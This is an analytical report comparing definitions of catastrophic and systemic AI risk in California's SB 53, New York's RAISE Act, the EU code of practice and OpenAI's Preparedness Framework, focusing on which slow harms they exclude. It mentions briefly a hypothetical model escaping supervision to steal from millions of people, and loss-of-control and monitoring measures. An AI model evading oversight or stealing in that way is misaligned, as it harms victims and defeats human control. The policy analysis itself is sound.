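| People harmed | "Mass casualties" | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Financial loss | At least $500 million of damage | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |
| Number of events | No limit; a series of cyberattacks could count | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
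| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for | Attacks that a model conducts or assists | Attacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
| Other grave harms | Yes, if of comparable severity | No | No |

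The casualty figure fell between July and September 2025, which widened the definition, but most of the other changes narrowed it. Some of them also affect sudden harms. For example, a cyberattack that a criminal directs with a model's help at every step would have met the July conduct requirement but may not meet the enacted one, because a human is supervising.

The removal of the words "scheme, or course of conduct" matters most for harm that builds up over time. If a model escaped supervision and stole $1,000 from each of two million people over a year, the total would be $2 billion. Under the July version of the bill, the thefts would clearly have been a scheme. Under the enacted law, the state would have to persuade a court that they were a single incident.

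The change from "rights in money or property" to "property" is harder to interpret. It mainly affects purely economic loss, meaning money people don't receive even though nothing they own was damaged or taken. If a cyberattack shut down a payment network for a week, shops might lose billions of dollars in sales. Under the July wording, a shop with a contract entitling it to payment could have called that entitlement a right in money. It can still argue that a contractual right is intangible property, but the argument is less direct. A shop that had only expected customers already had a weak claim under the July wording, and the change weakens it further.

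The exemption for share prices complicates this, because a court might infer from it that legislators meant to include other kinds of economic loss. The final wording probably makes purely economic loss harder to count without ruling it out. The change makes little difference for job losses, since a worker with no right to future wages had no "right in money" to lose under the July wording either.

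Even SB 1047 would have done little about slow harms. Its list of harms ended with a general phrase, which courts usually read as covering only things similar to the specific items before it, and every specific item was an attack, a weapon or a crime. Job loss and pollution would almost certainly not have qualified. Suicides encouraged by chatbots had a better chance, because deliberately encouraging suicide is a crime and the deaths would not have had to come from a single event. But someone would still have had to show that the deaths amounted to mass casualties and explain how a chatbot could have the intent that the crime requires.

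There is no good public explanation for the later narrowing. The September committee analysis reports that amendments narrowed and refined "various definitions" to address opponents' concerns, but gives no reason for removing "scheme, or course of conduct". In one passage it still uses the old phrase about money or property, so the committee's staff may not have thought the change important. When the San Francisco Public Press asked for records that might show who had influenced the bill, the Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. Wiener told the paper he couldn't recall key details of the late changes to the whistleblower provisions.

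The committee did give a reason for the definition as a whole. After his veto, Newsom had asked a working group of academics how California should regulate frontier models. The group recommended focusing on "marginal risk", the danger a foundation model adds to that already posed by older technology such as search engines. The committee argued that each kind of conduct on the list would previously have required an expert.

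The marginal risk test explains why the law excludes instructions that anyone can find online, but not why it excludes slow harms. Wiener has described people's fear of a "very, very rapid destruction of jobs unlike any other past technology". If that fear is justified, job loss is a marginal risk too. The test also gives no reason for requiring a single incident, since a new technology can cause many small harms as easily as one large one.

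Under section 22757.14, the California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) more broadly describes yearly recommendations for "appropriate updates to the law". Legislators can amend the definition of catastrophic risk whenever they like, but no official has a duty to tell them if it starts to look out of date. They won't learn of most slow harms from the state's annual summary of critical safety incidents either, because developers don't have to report those harms.

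SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk helps people worried about slow harms in one way, because it leaves more local rules in force than a wider definition would. The law overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This part of the law does not stop a city from regulating data-centre pollution or biased hiring software, and SB 53 also leaves developers' duties under other laws intact.

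### Whether narrow scope won the votes

California's SB 53 passed easily, and most of its opponents had softened by the end, but a comparison with SB 1047 makes it less convincing as evidence for the defenders' claim that narrow scope wins agreement.

SB 1047 also dealt only with catastrophic harm, and both houses passed it, with an Assembly vote of 41 to 9 (Fortune, 2024). Legislators were therefore willing to support a bill without a single-incident requirement. SB 1047 failed because Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, and ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or involved in critical decisions. If anything, he was asking for a bill that considered more kinds of harm, not fewer. Critics including OpenAI, Anthropic and the California Chamber of Commerce similarly argued, among other things, that the bill was "overly focused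 on catastrophic harms", according to a news report on techyes.

The votes on SB 53 don't show that tighter wording attracted support, because the margins were too large, and the bill changed too much between votes, to isolate the effect of any one phrase. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists a 37–0 Senate vote in May 2025, before Wiener added the safety rules. The bill then contained whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Wiener regarded these as the least controversial parts of SB 1047. The Assembly privacy committee approved the wider July version by 10 votes to 0 and the narrower September version by 12 to 1. The final votes were 59–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate.

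Many other changes could explain why Newsom signed the second bill, SB 53. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required developers to get outside audits and be able to shut their models down, and created a state board to oversee them. If a model caused harm, a first penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or $10 million for a $100 million training run. SB 53 has none of these requirements and limits penalties to $1 million per violation. Between July and September, legislators also dropped its audits, which would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to update who is covered.

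Wiener himself attributed the change from SB 1047 to SB 53 to objections over liability. He told two law professors on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025) that SB 1047 exposed developers to liability if they skipped safety testing and something bad happened. "That didn't fly," he said, so SB 53 became a transparency law. In its letter of support, Anthropic likewise praised the use of disclosure requirements instead of the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". When Newsom signed SB 53, he emphasised the balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive, and did not mention the range of harms the law covers.

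The remaining opponents, the Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, objected to the bill's revenue threshold, penalties and whistleblower rules, and to how it protected trade secrets. They did not ask for a shorter list of harms, and they wanted the bill to cover risky models from small developers as well.

The defenders' best evidence comes from a different bill. In 2024 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly privacy committee, tried to outlaw discriminatory AI in housing, finance, insurance and health care, with a $25,000 fine for each violation. KQED reported that she withdrew the bill after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment. The legislature passed SB 1047 in the same session, which fits the idea that legislators agree more easily on preventing catastrophe than on preventing discrimination. But her bill would have affected ordinary businesses across several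 industries, while SB 1047 applied to a handful of wealthy developers. The number of companies with reason to lobby may therefore have mattered more than the kind of harm.

Narrow scope could still have been necessary. Both of Wiener's bills were narrow, and nobody in California has tried a frontier law that also covers slow harms, so the two bills can't show how a broader one would have fared. Narrow scope wasn't enough to get the first bill signed, and weaker duties probably contributed more to the 2025 bill's success than narrow scope did.

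Those weaker duties also undermine one reason for a strict definition, which is that companies liable for harm need to know precisely which harms count. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish what they already do, and Wiener confirmed on the podcast that a developer with no safety policy could comply by saying so. Requiring them to also describe how they assess a few slower harms would add little work. Incident reporting still needs a precise definition, because missing a deadline can lead to a penalty, but legislators could have kept a short list of harms for incident reports and used a longer one for published frameworks.

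### Labour's response

In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (Zeff, 2025), Senator Scott Wiener said SB 53 was "never intended to cover the field". He acknowledged that AI also raises problems of discrimination, job loss, deepfakes and scams, and pointed to other bills that dealt with them. He chose catastrophic risk because AI researchers and startup founders in San Francisco had raised it with him. The conduct listed in SB 53 also closely matches the dangers that AI companies had already agreed to test for, in voluntary commitments that his office cited in support of the bill.

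*Wiener wants to regulate AI—but not help people whose jobs are destroyed* (2024), an article on the San Francisco news site 48 Hills, attacked SB 1047 for ignoring displaced workers. It pointed out that half a million Californians drive for a living, and complained that Wiener consulted industry leaders but wouldn't discuss taxing their profits.

The California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU California and a council of iron workers registered support for SB 53, as did TechEquity Action and Oakland Privacy. The registered opponents were business groups. Unions had reasons to back the bill whatever they thought of its definition of catastrophic risk, because it strengthened protection for whistleblowers and gave labour organisations three of the 14 seats on the body planning CalCompute. Their support shows that they preferred this bill to no bill, but it is little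 evidence of whether they agreed with leaving out job loss.

Scott Wiener has since moved towards his critics' position on taxes, though in a separate proposal. His congressional campaign platform (2026) proposes taxing companies that benefit from AI and spending the money on programmes that help displaced workers.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The original version covered death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The deaths did not have to arise from a single incident.

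Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The amended definition closely follows California's, with the same threshold of more than 50 people, the same kinds of model conduct and the single-incident requirement. It is therefore stricter about counting separate deaths together than the definition New York's legislature first approved. All four test harms fall outside it for the same reasons as in California.

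The two states differ more in how they enforce their laws. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

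## The EU code of practice and the place of discrimination

The European Union chose a much wider definition than California or New York. Its AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic risks", and Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- It is specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
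- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from a model's developer through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them.

The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, and fundamental rights in EU law include the right not to suffer discrimination. Recital 110, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles, lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. Recitals help judges interpret a law but don't create duties. Still, someone reading only the Act would expect biased hiring software to have a good chance of counting as a systemic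 risk.

Developers needed more detail than this, so the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, chose independent experts to write a code of practice. They had to turn a phrase like "society as a whole" into risks that a company could assess before it released a model. The final safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025, no longer included discrimination among the risks that every signatory must assess.

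### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The AI Office published the first draft of the code on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an explainer from the American think tank CSIS. The draft listed six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

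The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), which the European Commission dates to 19 December, folded automated research into loss of human oversight and kept the other five. It now described discrimination as "large-scale, illegal discrimination" and gave two examples. In the first, organisations might use models to make important decisions that illegally disadvantage large numbers of people. In the second, which almost exactly describes biased screening software, companies might build products on a biased model and spread its bias to many other systems.

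This draft also created a lower tier of "additional risks for consideration", which included threats to privacy, economic stability, the environment and human agency. The December text clearly puts discrimination in the upper tier. Some later accounts mistakenly say that discrimination became optional at this point, probably because of the new tier.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) cut the mandatory list of risks to four and moved discrimination to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration". Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* correctly attributes the demotion to this draft. *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, dates the draft to 11 March.

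| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | On the mandatory list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | On the mandatory list, if large-scale and illegal |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Signatories assess it if it is foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Final code, July 2025 | Four | Signatories must consider it, and assess it fully if they identify it as a systemic risk |

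Under the March version, signatories had to select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, provided that it was specific to their model's high-impact capabilities, so the common criticism that this version was voluntary is slightly too strong. The third draft's preamble added that a gap in the code did not relieve developers of responsibility for assessing systemic risks. But each developer would decide for itself whether discrimination met the condition, and one that wanted to avoid the work could easily argue that it didn't.

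Over the same months, the drafts gradually dropped the decline of public knowledge as a risk, with much less protest. In the first draft, the entry on manipulation included loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". These harms could come from millions of people relying on the same few models, without anyone trying to deceive them. The second draft still mentioned distortions of public discourse and knowledge, but as the result of manipulation campaigns. By March the entry covered only the "targeted distortion" of people's behaviour, and the final version refers to "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs. The entry no longer covers slow harms that occur without a manipulator. Manipulation itself stayed on the mandatory list, although OpenAI removed persuasion from its own safety framework that spring.

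### Whether discrimination is specific to advanced models

The drafters wrote in March that they had narrowed the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They stressed that some of the removed risks were serious, but thought the AI Act's rules for finished products, or other EU laws, dealt with them better.

The first of these reasons depends on a strict causal reading of Article 3(65). An old, weak language model can mark down applicants with foreign names. If a new, powerful model does the same, its extra power doesn't cause the harm, so the harm isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. Helping an amateur make a dangerous virus is different, because only a very capable model could do it.

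The digital rights group CDT Europe rejected this reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argued that the drafters had added a second test to the one in the Act. These duties already applied only to developers of highly capable models, and the draft would let those developers ignore any risk that did not come from the model's advantage over weaker ones. CDT Europe thought the scale of a model's use should count too. Companies are likely to build a wide range of products on the most advanced models, so an old kind of bias can affect far more people than before.

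CDT also argued that some discrimination passes even the strict test. It cited research which found that larger models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English even as they became better at understanding the dialect. If that pattern holds for the newest models, the same growth that makes them more capable also makes this bias worse. This evidence covers only one kind of bias, so it supports assessing discrimination but doesn't show that discrimination in general increases with capability.

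Legislators who had negotiated the AI Act also objected. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had led its work on the Act wrote to the Commission with the Spanish politician who had represented the member states. They said they had never intended to let developers of these models choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They argued that the drafters had confused the question of which developers have special duties with the question of which risks those developers must assess. In their view, a model's capabilities help determine whether its developer has these duties, but any developer that has them must assess every kind of systemic risk that the Act mentions.

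Neither side's reading fully fits the text. The legislators' reading gives little effect to the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which describe the risk and not the model. Those words are in Article 3(65), so the drafters did not invent the condition, and negotiators cannot change a law by explaining afterwards what they meant. But under the strict reading it is hard to see why Recital 110 mentions bias, since nearly every kind of bias also exists in weaker models. A reading between the two seems better. Advanced models are good enough for employers to trust them with decisions they would never have given to a weak one. On this view, the effect of bias on millions of job applications is specific to the new capabilities, even if the bias itself is old.

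The drafters also defended the shorter list in an explainer, saying they wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter from 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and 14 other organisations and individuals, replies that only one of the frameworks cited in the explainer set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination. A code based on these frameworks would therefore have the same omissions.

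They also feared that the drafters were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". This is possible, since a voluntary code achieves little if nobody signs it, but the letter gives no evidence that the pressure caused this particular change. The AI platform Hugging Face was also unhappy with the shorter list. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, it complained that the mandatory risks threatened to exclude smaller developers and researchers. It had objected to the mandatory risks since the first draft, so its concern was which risks were on the list as well as how many.

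### Whether application builders are better placed

The more practical defence of the change was that the companies building applications are better placed to prevent rights violations. The AI Act distinguishes a model, which is the general engine, from an "AI system", which is a product built for a purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants. Discrimination appears when someone uses the product, so the Act puts most duties to protect fundamental rights on those who provide or use systems.

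For hiring software, this division of labour has clear advantages. The company that builds the product knows which jobs it is for and what makes someone qualified. It can examine real decisions, hide applicants' names from the model, or have a person check rejections. The model's developer may not know that anyone is using its model to screen applicants. It also can't judge whether a difference in how the model treats people is unfair without knowing the job. For example, a preference for fluent German could be reasonable for a call centre job and illegal for a warehouse job.

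The argument is weaker when many products share one model. Suppose 20 small companies build screening tools on the same model. Each tool has assessed 2,000 majority applicants and 200 equally qualified minority applicants, and has accepted 30% of the first group but only 25% of the second. Each tool has therefore accepted 50 minority applicants instead of 60. An unbiased tool would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven, so a company could reasonably attribute it to chance. Across all 20 companies, however, the tools have accepted 1,000 minority applicants instead of 1,200, and chance would almost never produce that gap. The bias would be obvious to anyone who could combine the companies' records, but competitors rarely share them.

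The model's developer doesn't need those records to look for the bias. It can give the model thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or dialect, and compare the scores. Each of the 20 companies could run the same test, but they would be repeating one another's work. If they found a problem, they could mostly only work around it, for example by hiding names, and the model may still recognise a dialect from the way someone writes. The developer can change the training, which would help all 20 products.

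Sharing a model can also make discrimination worse for its victims. Suppose every screening tool wrongly rejects one in ten qualified minority applicants. If the tools make unrelated mistakes, such an applicant who applies to five employers has a one in 100,000 chance of being wrongly rejected by all five. If the tools make exactly the same mistakes because they rely on the same model, her chance is one in ten. With real products, the chance would fall somewhere in between. Each employer would see the same error rate either way, so none could tell from its own figures that some people were being rejected everywhere.

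The Act's rules for AI systems don't fully solve this. They classify recruitment software as high-risk, which brings extra duties, but a tool that ranks tenants for private landlords may escape that category unless it assesses their credit. CDT found gaps even in the rules for high-risk systems. Only public authorities and some private organisations have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. The company that builds the system must manage risks, but only those it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by giving users adequate technical information. CDT concluded that this duty doesn't cover bias from the underlying model. That probably goes too far, because the builder can sometimes filter the model's answers or switch to another model, but CDT is right that the builder can't be expected to repair the model itself.

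Companies that build products on AI models also depend on the models' developers for information. The third draft required developers to record how they looked for bias in their training data, but not to give those records to the companies using their models. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, raised a similar problem in its *Code of Practice Position Paper*. Only the AI Office would receive the developers' risk documentation, so companies would have to build products without knowing what the developers had checked. The institute expected this uncertainty to slow the adoption of AI. The drafters mentioned other laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, but these cover only some of these developers and uses.

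The best evidence against the drafters' argument is their own second draft, which listed the considerations they had used to choose the mandatory risks. One was that developers could meaningfully assess the risk, even if in some cases they could not reduce it themselves. Discrimination was among the risks they chose with this in mind. Three months later they decided that others should deal with discrimination, without explaining why assessment by developers had become less useful.

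Their December approach suggests a sensible division of duties. The developer would test its model for biases that might carry into many products and tell the builders what it found. The builders would check what those biases did in their own products. Builders are better placed to prevent discrimination in a particular product, so they should have duties of their own. But that isn't a good reason to excuse the developer, which is the only company that can correct the biases in the model they all share.

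### Two routes in the final code

The final code gives developers two routes for identifying systemic risks. The first consists of the four "specified systemic risks", which every signatory must assess for each model:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

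Measure 2.1 of the code also requires a signatory to list other risks that its model could pose, analyse them, and identify those that are systemic. Under Appendix 1.1, the signatory must draw on a long set of examples, including non-discrimination, public mental health, economic security, the environment, democratic processes and the concentration of power.

This partly reverses the March change. Discrimination is no longer in a list for "potential consideration", and developers can't skip the open route. All four of this subject's difficult cases now have a place in that route: biased screening under non-discrimination, job loss under economic security, turbine exhaust under the environment, and chatbot deaths under public mental health.

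If a developer identifies one of these as a systemic risk through the open route, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and continue to monitor it after release. It may not release the model unless it judges the risk acceptable.

The four specified risks still get stricter treatment. For these, a signatory must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. That flexibility is reasonable because a tester can define the point at which a model gives useful help with a nerve agent, but would struggle to define a level of capability at which job losses become unacceptable. However, the flexibility also makes it easier for a developer to choose vague criteria and then meet them.

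A developer could also drop discrimination earlier in the process. Every systemic risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, so the developer can put discrimination on its first list and then remove it under the strict causal reading. Samwald and colleagues list discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, along with capabilities that could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights. Both give the AI Office grounds to question the removal, but the code doesn't specify which reading is correct.

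The rules for serious incidents cover slow harms more directly. If a developer knows or has good reason to suspect that its model led to someone's death, even indirectly, it must report this within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement. It has 15 days to report serious harm to a person's mental or physical health, serious environmental damage, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer could therefore have to report a single suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, which SB 53 probably doesn't require. It could also have to report an illegally biased hiring tool if it learned about it.

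These reports can also affect the open route, because signatories must consider past incidents when they compile their lists. Suppose courts in several countries found that products built on one model had discriminated against applicants. Each case might be small, but together they would make it hard for the developer to leave discrimination off its list. Job loss is less likely to lead to such reports, because an employer that lawfully replaces its translators has usually broken no fundamental rights law.

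### Which harms the criteria favour

Appendix 1.2 describes what systemic risks are like, and a developer must use it to decide which risks on its list are systemic. Three characteristics are essential and repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). Six more are "contributing" characteristics, so a risk can be systemic without having all of them:

- It increases with a model's capabilities.
- It increases with a model's reach.
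- It can happen quickly, perhaps before anyone can respond.
- It can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A small number of actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

An engineered epidemic has nearly all of these characteristics. A model that can design a virus is more dangerous than one that can't, the disease could spread within weeks, the deaths can't be reversed, and one laboratory could start it. Only reach fits poorly, because a model with a single malicious user could be enough to cause an epidemic.

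Gradual job loss fits about four of the characteristics. More capable models can replace more workers, and wider use spreads the effect. Falling wages can reduce spending and tax revenue, which harms other people, and an occupation may be hard to rebuild once nobody is training for it. But job loss is usually slow, and it results from thousands of employers' decisions. The characteristics of speed and a small number of triggering actors therefore fit attacks better than most structural harms.

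Biased screening of job applicants is harder to classify. Its main danger is its reach, and repeated rejections can compound, because a long gap in employment gives the next employer a reason to reject the applicant. If many employers use the same model, a single training decision by its developer could affect all their applicants at once, so the harm could be traced to a small group of actors. But a developer that wants to leave discrimination out can describe the harm as diffuse by considering only the many employers involved.

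The first draft of the code described the speed of a risk as gradual, sudden or continuously changing, without suggesting that any of these made a risk more systemic. It also allowed for risks with no identifiable actor, which is close to the definition of structural harm. The second draft replaced this with considerations that included high velocity and small groups of actors. The drafters said they had used these considerations to create the list, but did not explain why a sudden harm should be more systemic than a gradual one.

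A plausible reason for leaving out slow harms is that officials may have time to respond to them, whereas the best chance to stop a sudden harm comes before a model's release. This reasoning holds only if someone is watching for the slow harm and can still repair the damage. A slow harm can become irreversible before anyone has measured it, so the drafters had good reason to keep irreversibility on the list.

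The essential characteristics are likely to exclude more harms than the contributing ones. Job loss meets the condition about high-impact capabilities more easily than discrimination does, because only very capable models can do much of a skilled worker's job. Pollution fits the condition worst, because it is linked to a model's capabilities only indirectly, through the extra computing that more capable models often need. The appendix mentions the environment as an example, but turbine exhaust will probably fail the condition that follows.

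### What the AI Office can check

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission can demand information, get access to a model and order a recall. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

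The AI Office can see much better than the public how developers use the open route. Before releasing a model, a signatory must normally send the Office a report that describes how it looked for risks of the kinds in Appendix 1.1, which systemic risks it found, and why it considers them acceptable. The signatory has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A developer that examined discrimination for months before deciding it was not a systemic risk might publish the same summary, with no mention of discrimination, as one that dismissed it in a paragraph. A summary that mentions only the four specified risks is therefore weak evidence of what a company considered.

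In March 2025, CDT warned that the third draft required outside assessors to examine only the risks the developer had chosen. The final code gives the AI Office a way to deal with risks that developers leave out. When signatories compile their lists, they must take account of relevant information that the Office or its scientific panel publishes, and they must interpret the code in line with the Office's guidance. The Office could publish evidence that biases in widely used models spread to many products, along with guidance that wide reach can make such a bias specific to high-impact capabilities. Developers would then find it much harder to leave out discrimination, even though the four specified risks would stay the same.

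## OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its safety framework

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, which since December 2023 had treated it as a possible source of catastrophe, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. The rewritten framework set five tests that a risk must pass before the company tracks it. No law required or prevented the change, so OpenAI could decide for itself which risks to include. The EU code of July 2025, by contrast, kept harmful manipulation on its mandatory list.

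### What tracking a risk commits a developer to

A frontier safety framework sets out what a developer must do based on what its model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first write a threat model, which describes how a capability could lead to severe harm, and then choose a threshold. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Before a release, staff run automated tests that show roughly whether the model has reached the threshold, and sometimes follow them with slower work such as laboratory studies. A group of senior employees reviews the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who make the decision.

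A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical", meaning it could open up a new route to severe harm, also needs them during development. Other developers make similar promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes commitments to halt development if a model gains a dangerous capability before the safeguards are in place.

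These commitments can require more computing and delay research. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began monitoring every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to work on the model. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Many research tasks stayed on hold until they met the new standard.

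OpenAI can still forbid harmful uses of a capability it doesn't track, and look for people who break the rules. But no test result for that capability will trigger the framework's safeguards or delay a release.

### Persuasion in the 2023 framework

The first version, which OpenAI (2023) published as a beta, explained the danger mainly in terms of cost. Strong persuasion is usually rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a polished podcast or a volunteer's conversation with one voter. A model could produce content of the same quality for almost nothing. OpenAI defined four levels:

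- Low: the model is about as persuasive as a poor-quality article.
- Medium: it matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person.
- High: it matches someone who can change opinion across a whole country, and could dramatically affect elections.
- Critical: it can convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest.

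OpenAI promised to release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and to stop developing any model that still scored critical. It described critical persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". It also admitted that its thresholds for persuasion and the other categories were speculative.

OpenAI used the levels for over a year. In December 2024, for example, it rated its o1 model medium for persuasion. In one test, the model replied to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Human judges rated its replies against ones that people had written.

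### The five tests and the harms they exclude

The 2025 framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. A risk must pass all five tests to join them:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of the capability can closely track the potential for that harm.
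- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could cause the outcome at that scale or cost, or with so few resources, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately once it happens, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

The plausibility test excludes few of the disputed harms, because it's easy to describe how AI could eliminate jobs or spread bias. The test is harder for accumulative risk to pass, because that risk develops through several other harms that worsen one another. The 2023 version also required a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody had identified. The new tests can't cover such a danger until someone has explained how it would work.

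The measurability criterion excludes harms that depend on how society uses a model, such as job loss. Instruments at the site can easily measure turbine exhaust, but no test of a model's capabilities would track it.

The severity test is much harder to meet than California's, which starts at more than 50 people or $1 billion. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. Suicides linked to chatbots would have to number in the thousands to meet it. However, the definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, and "economic damage" is broader than damage to property. If four million people each lost $50,000 a year in wages, the total would be $200 billion a year. Job loss could meet the test if lost wages count as damage, which OpenAI doesn't specify. A decline in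 public knowledge would meet it only if someone could express the harm in deaths or dollars.

Biased screening does not easily meet the net new test, because employers discriminated long before 2021. CDT Europe's point about the scale of a model's use would apply here too. Job loss meets the test more easily, because older software couldn't do most skilled work.

Only the last test deals directly with time. It excludes a slow harm that governments could repair, such as unemployment that retraining and public spending would reverse. But gradual disempowerment would qualify if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people could never recover their influence. It is hard to decide when to apply the test, because a developer that judges a slow harm at the start will probably call it repairable.

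OpenAI didn't invent this approach on its own. A footnote credits Meta's framework, published earlier in 2025, with informing the five tests in part.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because many of the problems require solutions at a "systemic or societal level" and because persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave (the Model Spec), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also cites OpenAI's support for state laws on labelling AI content and its work with C2PA, a group that develops technical standards for recording the origins of images and videos.

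Needing a societal solution is a weak reason to stop tracking a risk, because the risks OpenAI tracks need such solutions too. Its plan for a model with critical biological capabilities includes helping to improve public policy and pandemic preparedness, and its plan for cybersecurity includes contributing to better defences. It combines both efforts with its own safeguards. The remedies for persuasion also cover only part of the problem. Labels can show viewers that AI made a video, but someone talking to a chatbot usually knows it is AI and may be persuaded anyway.

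The other reason is hard to assess because OpenAI never says which of the five tests persuasion fails. The same sentence refers to a "specific definition of severe harms", which hints that persuasion fails the severity test. That would also explain why persuasion isn't among the framework's "research categories", a lower tier for capabilities that fail a test but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons in that tier, partly because nobody can study them fully without access to classified information. If persuasion's only problem were that it is hard to measure, it would have belonged there too.

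But a lack of severity would be hard to reconcile with what OpenAI wrote in 2023, since a tool for controlling nation-states could presumably cause a war or an economic collapse. There is also a good case that persuasion is net new, because OpenAI originally worried that models would make something scarce almost free. The company may have changed its mind about how persuasive models would become, or decided that the worst scenarios were too far-fetched. It should have said so, because readers could then have compared the claim with later evidence.

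### Whether a persuaded public would change course

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that only the "instantaneous or irremediable" test could explain the decision. He attacked this test when Meta first proposed it, but here he concedes that it has some merit. If people can deal with a harm after it starts, they have less reason to prepare for it. This is the best general argument for leaving out slow harms, and it also applies to many kinds of job loss and discrimination.

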